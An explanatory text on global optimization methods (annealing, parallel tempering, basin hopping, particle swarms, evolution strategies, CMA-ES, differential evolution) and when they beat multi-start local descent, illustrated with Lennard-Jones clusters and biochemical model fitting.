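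Fast cooling can trap the walk in a false minimum. Suppose the temperature starts at 10 and falls by 1% after every 100 steps, reaching 0.01 after about 69,000 steps. The logarithmic schedule with c = 5 would need about 10²¹⁷ steps to get that cold. If each step in a false minimum of depth 5 is an escape attempt that succeeds with probability exp(−5/T), the expected number of escapes is about 11 after T falls below 1, about one after it falls below 0.7, and only 0.04 after it falls below 0.5. The walk therefore freezes at about T = 0.7 and mostly stays in whichever basin it then occupies. Cooling ten times more slowly lowers the freezing temperature only to about 0.54.

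If the better of two equally wide basins has a loss lower by 1, a walk that freezes at temperature 0.7 ends in that basin about 81% of the time. With ten times as many steps, this rises to 86%. The chance that ten separate runs at the original speed all miss the better basin is less than one in ten million, so restarts are a much better use of the computation here. Reheating also lets the walk move between the basins again before it refreezes. In this example, raising the temperature back to 1 and cooling to 0.5 takes about 7,000 steps. Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest finding the freezing range by looking for a temperature at which the average loss changes rapidly.

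Restarts and reheating help much less if the wrong basin is far wider. If it contains 1,000 times as many points, a walk that freezes at T = 0.7 ends in the better basin only about 0.4% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten runs ends there is about 4%. At T = 0.1, the better basin's lower loss would outweigh the difference in width, and the walk would be about 22 times as likely to be in that basin as in the wrong one, but by then it can no longer cross the barrier.

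Results on practical problems are mixed. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis review experiments by Johnson and colleagues, who used this kind of fast cooling. On the travelling salesman problem, annealing did better than repeated descent with simple moves but consistently did worse than the specialised Lin–Kernighan method. On a graph-partitioning problem, it was at best about 5% better than older methods given the same computing time. Fast annealing is thus a reasonable general method when no good specialised one is available, though Hajek's theorem does not justify its use.

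### Parallel tempering

Parallel tempering searches at low temperatures without requiring the walk to cross barriers at those temperatures. It runs several copies of the search at once, each at its own temperature, and sometimes swaps the points of copies at neighbouring temperatures. A hot copy can cross a barrier, and a swap can then pass the point it finds to a colder copy. Earl and Deem, in *Parallel Tempering*, trace the idea to a 1986 paper by Swendsen and Wang. The series of temperatures is somewhat like the series of thresholds that multilevel splitting uses to estimate small probabilities.

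If copies at temperatures T and T′ have losses E and E′, they swap with probability

min[1, exp((1/T − 1/T′)(E − E′))].

Copies at temperatures of 0.5 and 1 always swap if the colder one has a loss of 3 and the hotter one has a loss of 1. If the losses are reversed, they swap about 14% of the time. This swap rule leaves the long-run distribution at each temperature unchanged.

*Strengths and Weaknesses of Parallel Tempering* (Machta, 2009) analyses a model with two wells separated by a barrier. A single cold walk takes time that grows exponentially with the barrier's height. When the wells are equally deep, parallel tempering takes time that grows only in proportion to the height, using a number of copies proportional to the square root of the height. In one simulation with unequal wells, a cold walk in the shallower well would have had a crossing probability of around e⁻¹²⁸. With parallel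 tempering, twelve copies settled into the right distribution with a characteristic time of about 11 rounds of attempted swaps. These results are somewhat optimistic, because the model assumes that each copy explores its own well instantly and that the hottest copy faces no barrier.

Machta also studied a "golf course", a flat landscape with a few tiny holes. Here a hot copy is no better than a cold one at finding the holes. Parallel tempering speeds up the search by at most a factor of the number of copies, and each copy needs its own evaluations, so it saves time on parallel processors but hardly any computation.

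### Basin hopping and the 38-atom cluster

A standard hard test for these methods is to find the lowest-energy arrangement of 38 atoms under the Lennard-Jones potential, in which atoms attract each other at moderate distances and repel each other when very close. The loss is the energy, measured in units of the attraction between one pair, and the parameters are the atoms' 114 coordinates. The best arrangement has an energy of −173.93, and its atoms are packed as in a common type of crystal. The second best, at −173.25, belongs to a different family of structures based on the icosahedron.

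In *The double-funnel energy landscape of the 38-atom Lennard-Jones cluster*, Doye, Miller and Wales mapped 6,000 local minima and the passes between them. They found two funnels, regions where downhill paths lead through many minima to one low point. The funnel containing the global minimum held 47 of the sampled minima, and the other, icosahedral funnel held 446. The lowest path found between the two best minima reaches an energy 3.54 above the second best.

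Slow cooling leads the cluster into the icosahedral funnel, which does not contain the global minimum. In *Thermodynamics and the Global Optimization of Lennard-Jones clusters*, Doye, Wales and Miller calculate that the cluster solidifies at a temperature of about 0.17, where this funnel is much more probable because it contains many more low-energy structures. The global minimum becomes more probable only below about 0.11, and at that temperature a climb of 3.54 has an acceptance probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. *Quantum annealing for materials* (2026) reports that standard simulated annealing apparently still could not find this cluster's global minimum, although a variant that used several linked copies found it efficiently.

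The cluster is also hard for parallel tempering. Machta warns that copies can become trapped when the favoured well changes with temperature while the barrier is high, as happens here. Even so, Neirotti, Calvo and colleagues used the method in *Phase changes in 38 atom Lennard-Jones clusters. I* to identify a temperature range below melting where the two families of structures coexist.

Basin hopping runs a local descent after each random jump and applies the Metropolis rule to the minimum it reaches. This gives every point in a basin the loss of that basin's minimum, which turns the surface into flat steps and leaves the global minimum unchanged. Wales and Doye, in *Global Optimization by Basin-Hopping and the Lowest Energy Structures of Lennard-Jones Clusters*, ran it at a constant temperature of 0.8, with jumps sized so that the walk accepted half of them. Four of five runs of 5,000 jumps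 found the best 38-atom arrangement, and the first success came within 1,000 jumps on average.

Removing the ridges between neighbouring minima is only part of the explanation, because the two funnels remain and the walk must still pass through poor minima to get from one to the other. Doye, Wales and Miller show that on the stepped surface, the walk has a substantial probability of being in the global minimum even at temperatures high enough for it to cross between the funnels. On the original surface, there is hardly any temperature range where both are true.

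Each jump requires a full local descent, so counting jumps understates the computation. If a descent takes 200 evaluations, 1,000 jumps take 200,000. For an easier cluster, separate descents from well-chosen random starts may do about as well as basin hopping. The best 55-atom arrangement lies at the bottom of a single funnel, and basin hopping finds it in fewer than 200 descents on average over a wide range of temperatures. *Improving structure search with hyperspatial optimization and TETRIS seeding* (2025) reports success rates of up to one in 100 for separate descents on the same cluster, using specially generated starting structures and an extra spatial coordinate.

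With 75 atoms, the best arrangement again lies in a separate funnel that is hard to enter. Wales and Doye found this arrangement in only four of 100 basin-hopping runs, or about once per 125,000 descents. The other 96 runs reached the best icosahedral structure and stayed in its funnel.

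## How particle swarms and evolution strategies share information

Particle swarms and evolution strategies are metaheuristics, general search procedures that can move to worse or distant points, and neither needs gradients. Both evaluate a population of points in every round, and the results for the whole population influence where the next points go. They share much more information than basin hopping, which follows one walk, or parallel tempering, whose copies affect each other only when they swap points.

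### The particle swarm update

In 1995 Kennedy and Eberhart, in *Particle Swarm Optimization*, turned a simulation of flocking birds into a search method. Each particle has a position x and a velocity v, and the program stores p, the best position that particle has visited. It also stores g, the best position that any particle has visited. In each round, every particle moves according to

v ← ωv + φ₁r₁(p − x) + φ₂r₂(g − x),

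x ← x + v.

- The inertia term, ωv, keeps the particle moving in its current direction.
- The second term pulls it towards its own best position. Kennedy and Eberhart called this pull "simple nostalgia".
- The last term pulls it towards the group best.

The multipliers r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn afresh for each coordinate.

The original version had ω = 1 and φ₁ = φ₂ = 2, so that particles would overshoot their targets about half the time. With these values, speeds grow without control unless the user caps them, as Poli, Kennedy and Blackwell (2007) explain in *Particle swarm optimization*. Many users instead lower ω during the run, for example from 0.9 to 0.4. Clerc and Kennedy made a cap unnecessary by multiplying the whole velocity update by a fixed constriction factor of 0.7298, which gives ω = 0.7298 and φ₁ = φ₂ = 1.49618. Swarms usually have 20 to 50 particles,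 and each particle requires one evaluation per round, so 30 particles use 3,000 evaluations in 100 rounds.

Kennedy and Eberhart also tested variants of the rule. Without inertia, the swarm was poor at finding global minima. When they replaced the two pulls with a single pull towards the midpoint between the particle's own best position, p, and the group's best, g, particles tended to settle there whether or not it was a minimum. When the pull towards g was much stronger than the pull towards p, the swarm rushed into local minima.

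### Crossing barriers without climbing them

Suppose a particle is at rest at x = 4 on the one-dimensional Rastrigin function. Its own best position is also 4, so only the group best, at x = 1, affects its velocity. If φ₂r₂ is 0.75, which is about average for the standard setting, the particle moves 0.75 × (1 − 4) = −2.25 and ends at x = 1.75. The loss falls from 16 to 13.06.

On the way, the particle passed barriers near x = 3.52 and x = 2.51, where the loss is 32.3 and 26.3, without evaluating the loss at any point on them. Simulated annealing with short proposals would have to climb 16.4 to leave the minimum near 3.98, and then 17.3 to leave the next one. At a temperature of 1, the acceptance probability for the first climb is less than one in ten million. Annealing can also jump barriers if its proposals are long enough, but the user has to choose their length. In a swarm, the distances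 between remembered positions set the step length. The swarm also has no acceptance test, so a particle always moves, even to a much worse point, and the stored best positions keep the earlier progress.

In the next step of the example, average pulls take the particle from 1.75 to about −0.45, which is inside the basin of the global minimum. The loss there is still 19.8, because the point is near the basin's rim. This is higher than the loss at either stored position, so neither changes, and the following step takes the particle to 0.68, outside the basin again. A local descent from −0.45 would have reached the global minimum. The swarm compares only the losses of the points it evaluates, so a particle can enter the right basin and leave without the swarm storing a point from it.

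### How swarms stop in the wrong place

A particle stays where it is if its velocity is zero and its position is both its own best and the group best, because every term in the update is then zero. It moves again only if another particle improves the group best. If every particle is in this state, the search ends, even if the swarm is not at a minimum. For example, a swarm at rest at x = 0.3 on the Rastrigin function would stay there, although the slope is about 60 and the global minimum is close by. BFGS would continue downhill from that point.

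Swarms approach this state because their steps shrink as the stored positions come together. Andriciuc, Popescu and Turturean (2026), in *Non-Gaussianity of the Stagnation Law in Particle Swarm Optimization*, study a single coordinate of a particle while p and g stay fixed. When φ₁ and φ₂ both equal c, the variance of the position settles to a finite value if ω is between −1 and 1 and

12(1 − ω²) − c(7 − 5ω) > 0.

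At ω = 0.7298, this allows c up to about 1.67. The standard value of 1.496 is inside the limit, but the original values, ω = 1 and c = 2, are outside it. For the standard setting, their formulas give positions centred midway between p and g, with a standard deviation of about 1.04 times the distance between them. With p = 1.75 and g = 1, as in the example, the standard deviation is 0.78, which is enough to keep reaching neighbouring basins. The standard deviation is zero if p and g coincide.

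Most convergence analyses of swarms make similar simplifications. *Analyzing Convergence and Rates of Convergence of Particle Swarm Optimization Algorithms* (2013) repeats Pedersen's criticism that such analyses often assume a single particle, no randomness and fixed best positions. These analyses help in choosing ω and φ, but they show only when particles settle, without establishing that the point where they settle is a minimum.

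Earlier work by Schmitt and Wanka showed that in one dimension a particle swarm finds a local minimum with probability 1. In several dimensions, it can fail to do so even on very easy functions. In *Explanation of Stagnation at Points that are not Local Optima*, Rass, Schmitt and Wanka (2015) saw swarms of three particles with standard settings stop away from the minimum of the ten-dimensional sphere function, the sum of the squared coordinates.

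They explain that the swarm's movement can die out much faster in some coordinates than in others. Suppose the loss is x² + y² and the particles are near (3, 1), spread over a distance of 1 in x but only a millionth in y. Differences in x change the loss by several units, while differences in y change it by about two millionths. Whether a new position counts as an improvement therefore depends almost entirely on x, so nothing steers y towards zero, and its spread keeps shrinking. Rass and colleagues prove that such a swarm eventually stagnates for good with probability 1, under assumptions that their experiments support mainly for small swarms. A slightly modified rule that keeps the particles moving when they have almost stopped does reach a local minimum with probability 1.

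Another way to try to stop the swarm from gathering in one place too early is to limit which particles share information. In a ring, each particle responds only to the best position found by itself and its two neighbours. With 20 particles, a discovery takes at least ten rounds to influence the particle on the opposite side, so other parts of the ring can explore other basins in the meantime. Poli and colleagues report that rings converge more slowly than fully connected swarms but are less vulnerable to local minima. A grid with four neighbours per particle did relatively well in tests on five functions. Poli and colleagues also describe work by Mendes that measured how often each arrangement found the right basin and how low a loss it reached. The two measures were largely unrelated, so an arrangement that is good at finding the right basin may be poor at finding its lowest point.

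Some versions make particles bounce apart or relocate when they get too close. Van den Bergh proposed adding randomness and restarts, which let the swarm visit one local minimum after another and, given enough time, reach the global one. A restart also discards the information the swarm has gathered, so it brings back some of the inefficiency of multi-start.

### The evolution-strategy gradient

An evolution strategy samples points around a centre and moves the centre towards those with low losses. The simplest form of this strategy is gradient descent on a smoothed version of the loss.

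Let e be a vector of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and let s be the size of the perturbation. The smoothed loss at x is the average loss at the perturbed points, F(x) = E[f(x + se)]. With z = x + se, this average is the integral of f(z) times the normal density centred at x with standard deviation s. Only the density depends on x. Its gradient with respect to x is the density multiplied by (z − x)/s², which equals e/s. Therefore

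∇F(x) = E[f(x + se) e] / s.

The right-hand side contains no derivatives of f, so a program can estimate it by evaluating the loss at random points and averaging. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) derives the same kind of formula for any sampling distribution whose log-density is differentiable. Researchers have since applied the method to language models with billions of weights.

A common refinement is to evaluate f at pairs of points, x + se and x − se, and average [f(x + se) − f(x − se)]e/(2s) over the pairs. The mean is the same as without pairing, but any constant in the loss cancels, so it adds no noise.

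For the one-dimensional Rastrigin function, the average has an exact formula:

F(x) = 10 + s² + x² − 10 exp(−2π²s²) cos 2πx.

The smoothing leaves the bowl, x², unchanged apart from a constant, and shrinks the ripples.

| Perturbation size s | Ripple amplitude | Local minima in the usual box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 11 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 1 |

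The extra minima disappear at s ≈ 0.44, and the smoothed function becomes convex at s ≈ 0.52. Sato and Iiduka (2024), in *Explicit and Implicit Graduated Optimization in Deep Neural Networks*, derive the same ripple factor but drop a factor of π in a later line, so they put the convexity threshold at 0.917.

The earlier BFGS run started at x = 3.9, where the slope is −29.1, so its first step went away from the origin. With s = 0.5, the smoothed slope at the same point is +7.5, so a descent step goes towards the origin. An estimate of the smoothed slope from twenty pairs of evaluations has a typical error of about 3.3.

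In more dimensions, changes in the other coordinates add noise to the estimate, so the number of evaluations needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the dimension. The number of random starts needed for multi-start grows exponentially, and in ten dimensions it takes more than 50 billion to have a 99% chance of reaching the global basin. A rough calculation suggests that an evolution strategy with s = 0.5, starting with every coordinate at 3.9, would nearly always reach that basin with 20 steps of 1,000 pairs each, or 40,000 evaluations.

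*Multivariable Extremum Seeking for Locally Lipschitz Objectives* (2026) shows a related effect with a different form of smoothing that removes the ripples exactly. In simulations from eight starting points on the two-dimensional Rastrigin function, its method went almost straight to the origin. A conventional method with perturbations of the same size made progress at first but stopped near local minima, because its average motion did not follow the gradient of the smoothed function.

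The Rastrigin function suits smoothing unusually well because the bottom of its bowl is also its global minimum. On other functions, smoothing can erase the best minimum. If that minimum is a bell-shaped hole with a standard deviation of 0.05, perturbations with s = 0.5 reduce its depth to about a tenth in one dimension and about a ten-billionth in ten. The strategy would then move toward the bottom of the broad basin around the hole.

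A large s removes more false minima but makes the final answer less precise. In *When to be critical?* (2023), an evolution strategy with a fixed s got stuck on the Rastrigin function. A genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines a population of candidates, did better. Graduated optimization starts with a large s and lowers it in stages, much as annealing lowers the temperature.

Lowering s causes another problem because the gradient formula divides by s. *Improving Evolutionary Strategies with Generative Neural Networks* (2019) describes the plain method as unstable when the sampled points are close together, so it cannot locate a minimum precisely. The usual solution is the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the sampling distribution. For the centre, this multiplies the gradient by s², so the step becomes proportional to s E[f(x + se) e] and no longer requires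 dividing by a small number.

### What covariance adaptation adds

The method above samples equally widely in every direction, which is inefficient in a long, narrow valley. The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) changes the shape of its sampling distribution as it runs. *Integer Natural Evolution Strategies* (2026) still describes it as the state of the art among evolution strategies for continuous problems.

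Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, sets out the procedure. In each generation:

1. Sample λ points from a normal distribution with mean m and covariance σ²C, where σ is the overall step size and C is a matrix that controls the shape.
2. Evaluate the points and rank them by loss.
3. Move m to a weighted average of the better points, usually about the best half, with the most weight on the best.
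4. Stretch C along the directions of the successful steps.
5. Increase σ if recent moves of m mostly point the same way, and reduce it if they mostly cancel out.

The search uses only the ranks of the losses, so taking the logarithm of a positive loss would not change it. Using ranks also stops one extreme value from dominating an update, though the method no longer follows the smoothed loss exactly.

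On a quadratic bowl, the best covariance matrix C for CMA-ES is proportional to the inverse of the Hessian. BFGS also estimates the inverse Hessian, but it uses gradients, while CMA-ES adapts C using successful sampling steps. At the minimum of the Rosenbrock function, the contour ellipses are about 50 times as long as they are wide, and a well-adapted C produces a cloud of samples with the same proportions.

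A single small population contains too little information to estimate C, so CMA-ES averages over many generations. Hansen gives a time scale of about n²/μ generations for n parameters, where μ, the effective number of selected points, is typically a quarter of the population size λ. That is about 4n² evaluations, or 40,000 for 100 parameters, whatever the population size. C is also as large as the matrix H in BFGS, so large neural networks need a simpler version.

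CMA-ES also uses an evolution path, a running sum of its moves that gives more weight to recent ones. A step and its opposite change C in the same way, so a single step can only mark a line as promising, not a direction along it. Moves that repeatedly go the same way add up in the path, while moves back and forth largely cancel. The path therefore helps C stretch along a valley floor rather than across it, especially when the population is small.

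### Differential evolution

Differential evolution, which Storn and Price introduced in the 1990s, computes its steps from differences between population members. For each member x, it picks three others at random, a, b and c, and forms a + F(b − c), where F is a constant, often between 0.5 and 1. It then combines some coordinates of this point with the remaining coordinates of x, and replaces x with the result if that does not increase the loss.

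On the Rastrigin function, suppose three members have settled in the minima at a = 0.995, b = 1.990 and c = 3.980. With F = 0.5, the new point is 0.995 + 0.5 × (1.990 − 3.980) = 0, which is the global minimum. The new point lands exactly there because the minima are evenly spaced, so this would not happen on the distorted version of the function that Finck and colleagues define. In general, the steps are long while the population is spread out and short once it has gathered in one basin. If all the members coincide, every difference is zero and the search stops, as in a particle swarm.

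### What a population gains and loses

Multi-start chooses each starting point without using the results of earlier runs, whereas a population uses past evaluations to decide where to sample. Using them helps when good minima tend to lie near other good minima. On the Rastrigin function, low points are on average closer to the origin, so moving towards them is a good strategy even though most of them lie outside the global minimum's basin. On a flat surface with one small hole, like the golf course that Machta studied, earlier evaluations don't help locate the hole.

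The population may lose its diversity and gather in one basin before it has explored the others. A small detail in the update can cause this. Suppose the loss falls steadily and without limit in one direction, and each generation keeps the best third of a normally distributed sample. The mean of the selected points is 1.09 standard deviations further down the slope. If the next generation takes its variance from the spread of these points around their own mean, the variance falls to 28% of its old value. Each later move is then 53% as long as the one before, so the search stalls after moving 2.3 initial standard deviations in total, even though the loss is still falling. Hansen warns of this premature convergence in an algorithm called EMNA, and notes that the cross-entropy method uses almost the same estimate. CMA-ES instead calculates the variance around the old mean. In this example, that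 makes the variance 47% larger than before, so the steps get longer.

Selection alone can also remove diversity. *On the utility of the multimodal problem generator* tracks a genetic algorithm with 100 members searching for the highest of 100 peaks. By generation 16, every member was near the same peak. Larger populations succeeded more often, but even 51,200 members found the highest peak in only 65% of runs, and the number of evaluations grew in proportion to the population. If every peak attracted an equal share of starting points, about 105 independent hill climbs would have the same 65% chance of success.

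A larger population helps more on the Rastrigin function, where averaging over many points reveals the underlying bowl. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) reports that its method found the global optimum reliably with 100 members but not with 20. *On the Interaction of Adaptive Population Control with Cumulative Step-Size Adaptation* (2024) argues for a small population at two stages of the run, when the search is far from the global minimum and the bowl dominates, and when it is inside a single basin.

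On other functions, a larger population can make the result worse. If a misleading basin has points that score better than most early in the search, a larger population is more likely to include one of them, and selection then draws the rest into that basin. *A Large Population Size Can Be Unhelpful in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2012) proves that this happens on a constructed problem, where the success rate becomes extremely low as the population grows. It suggests larger steps as a partial remedy.

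Adding members after the population has gathered in a false minimum usually comes too late. *Population Control meets Doob's Martingale Theorems* (2020) proves that even exponential population growth is not enough if the step size is already shrinking exponentially. Suppose leaving the basin requires a jump of 1. With a step size of 0.25, 100 samples have about a 0.6% chance of including such a jump. If the step size then halves and the population doubles, the chance falls to about one in four trillion. Restarting with a large step size and a larger population is more promising.

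## When global search repays its cost

Many people who fit biological models regard global search as a necessity. *BioPreDyn-bench*, a collection of test problems for such models, gives the usual argument. Fitting a large nonlinear model to noisy data generally produces several local minima, gradient-based methods may stop in a poor one, and so users need a global method. That argument does not yet favour a particle swarm or an evolution strategy, because multi-start also gets past local minima. A metaheuristic is likely to be the better choice only if most of these conditions hold:

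- The loss has many true minima, so random starts seldom reach the best basin.
- Good minima tend to lie near other good minima, so earlier evaluations show where to look next.
- The user can afford the thousands of evaluations that a population needs.
- Accurate gradients are unavailable or take too long to compute.

### Where the good minima lie

A loss has global structure if a large-scale trend makes good minima likely to lie near other good minima. The Rastrigin function has a great deal of it, because its dents get deeper towards the centre of the bowl. A small change puts the best minimum far from where the trend leads:

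g(x) = 10 + x² − 10 cos 2πx − 20 exp(−50(x − 4)²).

The last term creates a narrow hole at the bottom of the existing dent near x = 4 and hardly changes the loss elsewhere. It lowers the minimum there from 15.92 to −4.01, making it the global minimum, since the loss at the origin is still 0.

Smoothing now misleads the search. Perturbations of size 0.5 reduce the hole's depth from 20 to about 3.9, which is too shallow to reverse the slope of the bowl, so the smoothed loss has a single minimum, at the origin. The smoothed loss has a slope of 8 at x = 4, so an evolution strategy that starts at the bottom of the best minimum moves away from it. Independent descents do as well as before, because the hole lies inside a basin that already existed and is still about 1 wide. 45 random starts are still enough for a 99% chance of success.

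An evolution strategy that passes x = 4 on its way to the origin may sample the hole, so it is worth storing the best sampled point and starting a descent from there. A strategy that starts to the left of the origin will never come close to the hole. Independent starts don't use the trend, so it can't mislead them, but in ten dimensions they would fail too because the best basin would be one among 26 billion.

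One way to measure global structure is to correlate each point's loss with its distance from the best point. *ExaTune* (2026) treats a correlation above 0.15 as strong structure and one below −0.15 as deceptive, meaning the loss tends to fall as the search moves away from the best point. The one-dimensional Rastrigin function has a correlation of about 0.71. The hole near x = 4 reduces it to about 0.12, which counts as weak. The drawback is that the user must already know the best point.

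In *The Dispersion Metric and the CMA Evolution Strategy*, Lunacek and Whitley proposed a measure that avoids this. The user draws random points, keeps the best few per cent and measures the average distance between them. A function has low dispersion if this distance shrinks as the selection becomes stricter. On the bowl x² between −5 and 5, random points are 3.3 apart on average, and the best tenth are only 0.33 apart. If the loss has two equal wells, at −2.5 and 2.5, the best tenth are 2.6 apart and the best hundredth are still 2.5 apart, because half of all pairs have one point in each well. The average position of these points is 0, on the ridge between the wells, so a method that moves its centre to the average of its best samples gets poor guidance at first.

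*Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) reports that CMA-ES did very well on a low-dispersion function and badly on the Schwefel function, which has high dispersion. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm handled the Schwefel function easily, so high dispersion does not make a problem hard for every method. Dispersion may not fully explain CMA-ES's poor result, because the algorithm also wasted many early evaluations on points outside the permitted region.

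Lunacek and colleagues also designed a function with two funnels. *MF-EDA* (2026) gives its simplest form, the lower of two bowls:

min{ Σ(xᵢ − μ₁)², wd + s Σ(xᵢ − μ₂)² }.

The global minimum is at the bottom of the first bowl. The bottom of the second is higher by wd, where d is the number of dimensions, but the second bowl is wider when s is less than 1. With μ₁ = 2.5, μ₂ = −2.5, w = 1, s = 0.5 and every coordinate between −5 and 5, the first bowl covers 47% of the search box in one dimension, about 19% in ten and about 6% in thirty. Multi-start still works, since 80 starts are enough for a 99% chance of success in thirty dimensions. A single population is more likely to gather in the second bowl, where most of its early points lie.

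Lunacek, Whitley and Sutton (2008), in *The impact of global structure on search*, showed that exploration can lead a population into worse regions when the local minima have no predictable arrangement. On two-funnel functions whose best minimum was in the smaller funnel, CMA-ES without restarts became less likely to find it as the population grew. According to *Empirical review of standard benchmark functions using evolutionary global optimization* (2012), Lunacek's group designed a version of these functions with Rastrigin ripples to imitate the 38-atom cluster, a physical problem on which slow cooling leads simulated annealing into the wrong funnel.

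### What no method can guarantee

Without some knowledge of the loss, no method is guaranteed to find the global minimum in a reasonable time. Suppose the parameters lie in a cube with sides of length 1 and the loss is Lipschitz, meaning that there is a constant L such that changing every parameter by at most r changes the loss by at most Lr. To get within e of the lowest loss, a user can evaluate a grid of points 2e/L apart, since every point in the cube is then within e/L of a grid point in each coordinate. With d parameters, this takes about (L/(2e))^d evaluations.

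In the worst case, no method can do much better. Suppose a method evaluates the loss at fewer points than the grid and finds the same value at each. Then some cube with sides of about 2e/L contains none of those points, and the loss could dip by e inside it. Gradients would not reveal the dip if the loss were flat everywhere else. When L/2e is 50, the grid has 50 points in one dimension, 2,500 in two and about 10¹⁷ in ten. The number of evaluations required in d dimensions grows like (L/e)^d, so every practical global method gives up the guarantee. However, a real fitting loss is not constructed to make its minimum hard to find, and if its best basin fills a tenth of the space, a few dozen descents will probably find it.

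The no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997, concerns average performance rather than the worst case. If there are finitely many points and possible losses, any two methods that never evaluate the same point twice perform equally well on average over all the ways of assigning losses to points.

For example, with three points and losses of 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions. If a method finds a loss of 1 at the first point, four functions remain. Two of them have a loss of 0 at the second point, and two have a loss of 0 at the third, so the first result gives no reason to try one before the other.

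The theorem gives every function equal weight, and almost all functions have no pattern, so it does not imply that all methods are equally good on real problems or that random search is as good as descent. With 100 points in a row and 100 possible loss levels, fewer than one function in 10⁶⁰ changes by ten levels or less at every step. Most losses used in fitting do change gradually, so slopes and earlier evaluations usually contain useful information. The theorem does mean that a method that does better on one kind of function must do worse on others, so anyone who calls an optimizer the best needs to state what kind of problem it is best for.

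### The price of a gradient

A descent method uses the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, while each evaluation in a swarm gives only one number, the loss at that point. The size of this advantage depends on how much computation the gradient takes. Finite differences, a crude method that changes each parameter slightly in turn, take d + 1 evaluations for d parameters.

Reverse-mode differentiation computes the gradient using only a small multiple of the computation for one evaluation of the loss, whatever d is. Suppose the loss is u², where u = ab + c, and a = 2, b = 3 and c = 1. The program first computes u = 7 and a loss of 49, then works backwards. The derivative of the loss with respect to u is 2u = 14. Increasing a by a small amount increases u by b times as much, so the derivative with respect to a is 14 × 3 = 42. Similarly, the derivative is 14 × 2 = 28 for b and 14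 for c. The program computes the 14 once and uses it for all three derivatives. In a longer calculation, each forward operation adds only a few operations backwards. The whole gradient of a model with a million parameters therefore takes the equivalent of a few evaluations, whereas finite differences would need a million and one. The program has to store the intermediate values, which can take a lot of memory, or recompute them.

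A common way to compute exact derivatives for differential equation models is to solve the original equations together with sensitivity equations, which describe how each quantity in the model changes when a parameter changes. The number of extra equations grows with the number of parameters, but the solver can share much of the computation between them. In *Lessons Learned from Quantitative Dynamical Modeling in Systems Biology*, Raue, Schilling and colleagues (2013) found sensitivity equations about ten times faster than finite differences on a model with 115 parameters. Adjoint sensitivities, the counterpart of reverse-mode differentiation, avoid most of this growth, and Kreutz cites a report that they are the most efficient choice for large models.

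By Hansen's estimate, CMA-ES takes about 4n² evaluations to learn its covariance matrix, or 53,000 for 115 parameters. Suppose one local descent uses 100 gradients and the best basin fills a fraction p of the search region, so multi-start needs 1/p runs on average. The last column of the table gives the rough value of p at which multi-start would also need 53,000 evaluations, on average, to reach the best basin.

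| How the program computes the gradient | Evaluations per gradient | Evaluations per descent | Break-even basin share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences | 116 | 11,600 | 22% |
| Sensitivity equations, ten times faster | about 12 | 1,200 | 2.3% |
| Adjoint or reverse mode, assumed equal to 5 evaluations | 5 | 500 | 0.9% |

If the best basin fills 10% of the region, multi-start needs about 116,000 evaluations with finite differences and only 12,000 with sensitivity equations. The choice of derivative method can therefore change which search is better. The comparison favours CMA-ES by assuming that it ends in the right basin once it has learned the matrix. However, CMA-ES may get there before it has fully learned the matrix, in which case it would need fewer evaluations than estimated.

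The comparison between global search and local descent changes when gradients aren't available. This happens when a design problem includes yes-or-no choices, or when the loss comes from a physical experiment or from commercial software whose code the user can't differentiate.

### The disagreement over biochemical models

Researchers have tested these arguments on biochemical models for more than twenty years, with conflicting results. In *Parameter Estimation in Biochemical Pathways*, Moles, Mendes and Banga (2003) tried several global methods on a model of three chained enzyme reactions and the genes that control them, with 36 unknown parameters. Only evolution strategies solved the problem. Moles and colleagues concluded that such methods were the best available candidates, although they cannot guarantee a global minimum.

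Multi-start failed on the same problem in a later test. Rodriguez-Fernandez, Egea and Banga (2006), in *Novel metaheuristic for parameter estimation in nonlinear dynamic biological systems*, ran a local least-squares method from 100 starting points, and none of the runs reached the global minimum. If the best basin had filled 10% of the search region and every run had converged, the chance of all 100 missing it would have been about one in 38,000. Either the basin was much smaller than that or many of the runs stopped early. The solver, N2FB, estimates derivatives by finite differences, which could have caused early stops.

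Raue and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion on two models of how cells respond to erythropoietin, a hormone that controls the production of red blood cells. The smaller model describes the hormone's receptor. The larger one describes the signals that the receptor sends into the cell, and has 115 parameters and 541 data points. Most parameters could vary over six orders of magnitude. Raue and colleagues ran 15 methods 100 times each on both models:

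- Twelve were stochastic methods that made no use of derivatives, including particle swarms, differential evolution, two versions of CMA-ES, a genetic algorithm and pure random search.
- Two were multi-start descent from Latin hypercube samples, one with finite differences and one with sensitivity equations.
- One was a hybrid of global search and local descent.

Multi-start with sensitivity equations was the most reliable and fastest method. About 30–40% of its runs reached the global minimum of the smaller model, and about 10% reached that of the larger one. Raue and colleagues treat these rates as estimates of how much of the search space each global minimum's basin occupies. The hybrid did equally well on the smaller model but needed considerably more computation. None of the twelve stochastic methods found the global minimum reproducibly on either model, though particle swarm was among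 the better ones on both.

True local minima were also rare. Raue and colleagues counted a minimum as real if several runs ended at the same loss, and found three local minima in the smaller model and five in the larger. This would miss a minimum that only one run reached. If the five are in addition to the global minimum, the larger model matches the earlier example of 100 runs and six minima, which had about a one-in-three chance of missing at least one. Even so, the count is far below the numbers people often cite when they recommend stochastic search.

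### False minima from inaccurate derivatives

Raue and colleagues attribute many apparent minima to errors in the derivatives. With finite differences, the estimated slope is (F(θ + h) − F(θ))/h, where h is a small change in the parameter θ. A computer can solve the model's differential equations only approximately, so both values of F contain errors. If each error can be as large as 10⁻⁶ and h is also 10⁻⁶, the estimated slope can be wrong by as much as 2.

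Near a minimum where the curvature is 1, the true slope is smaller than 2 everywhere within 2 units. The error in the slope can be larger than the slope itself there and point the search the wrong way. The line search then finds no lower point, and the run stops. At 2 units away, the loss is 2 above the minimum, and if the parameters are in powers of ten, that distance is a factor of 100. Separate runs stop in different places with different losses, which looks like many local minima.

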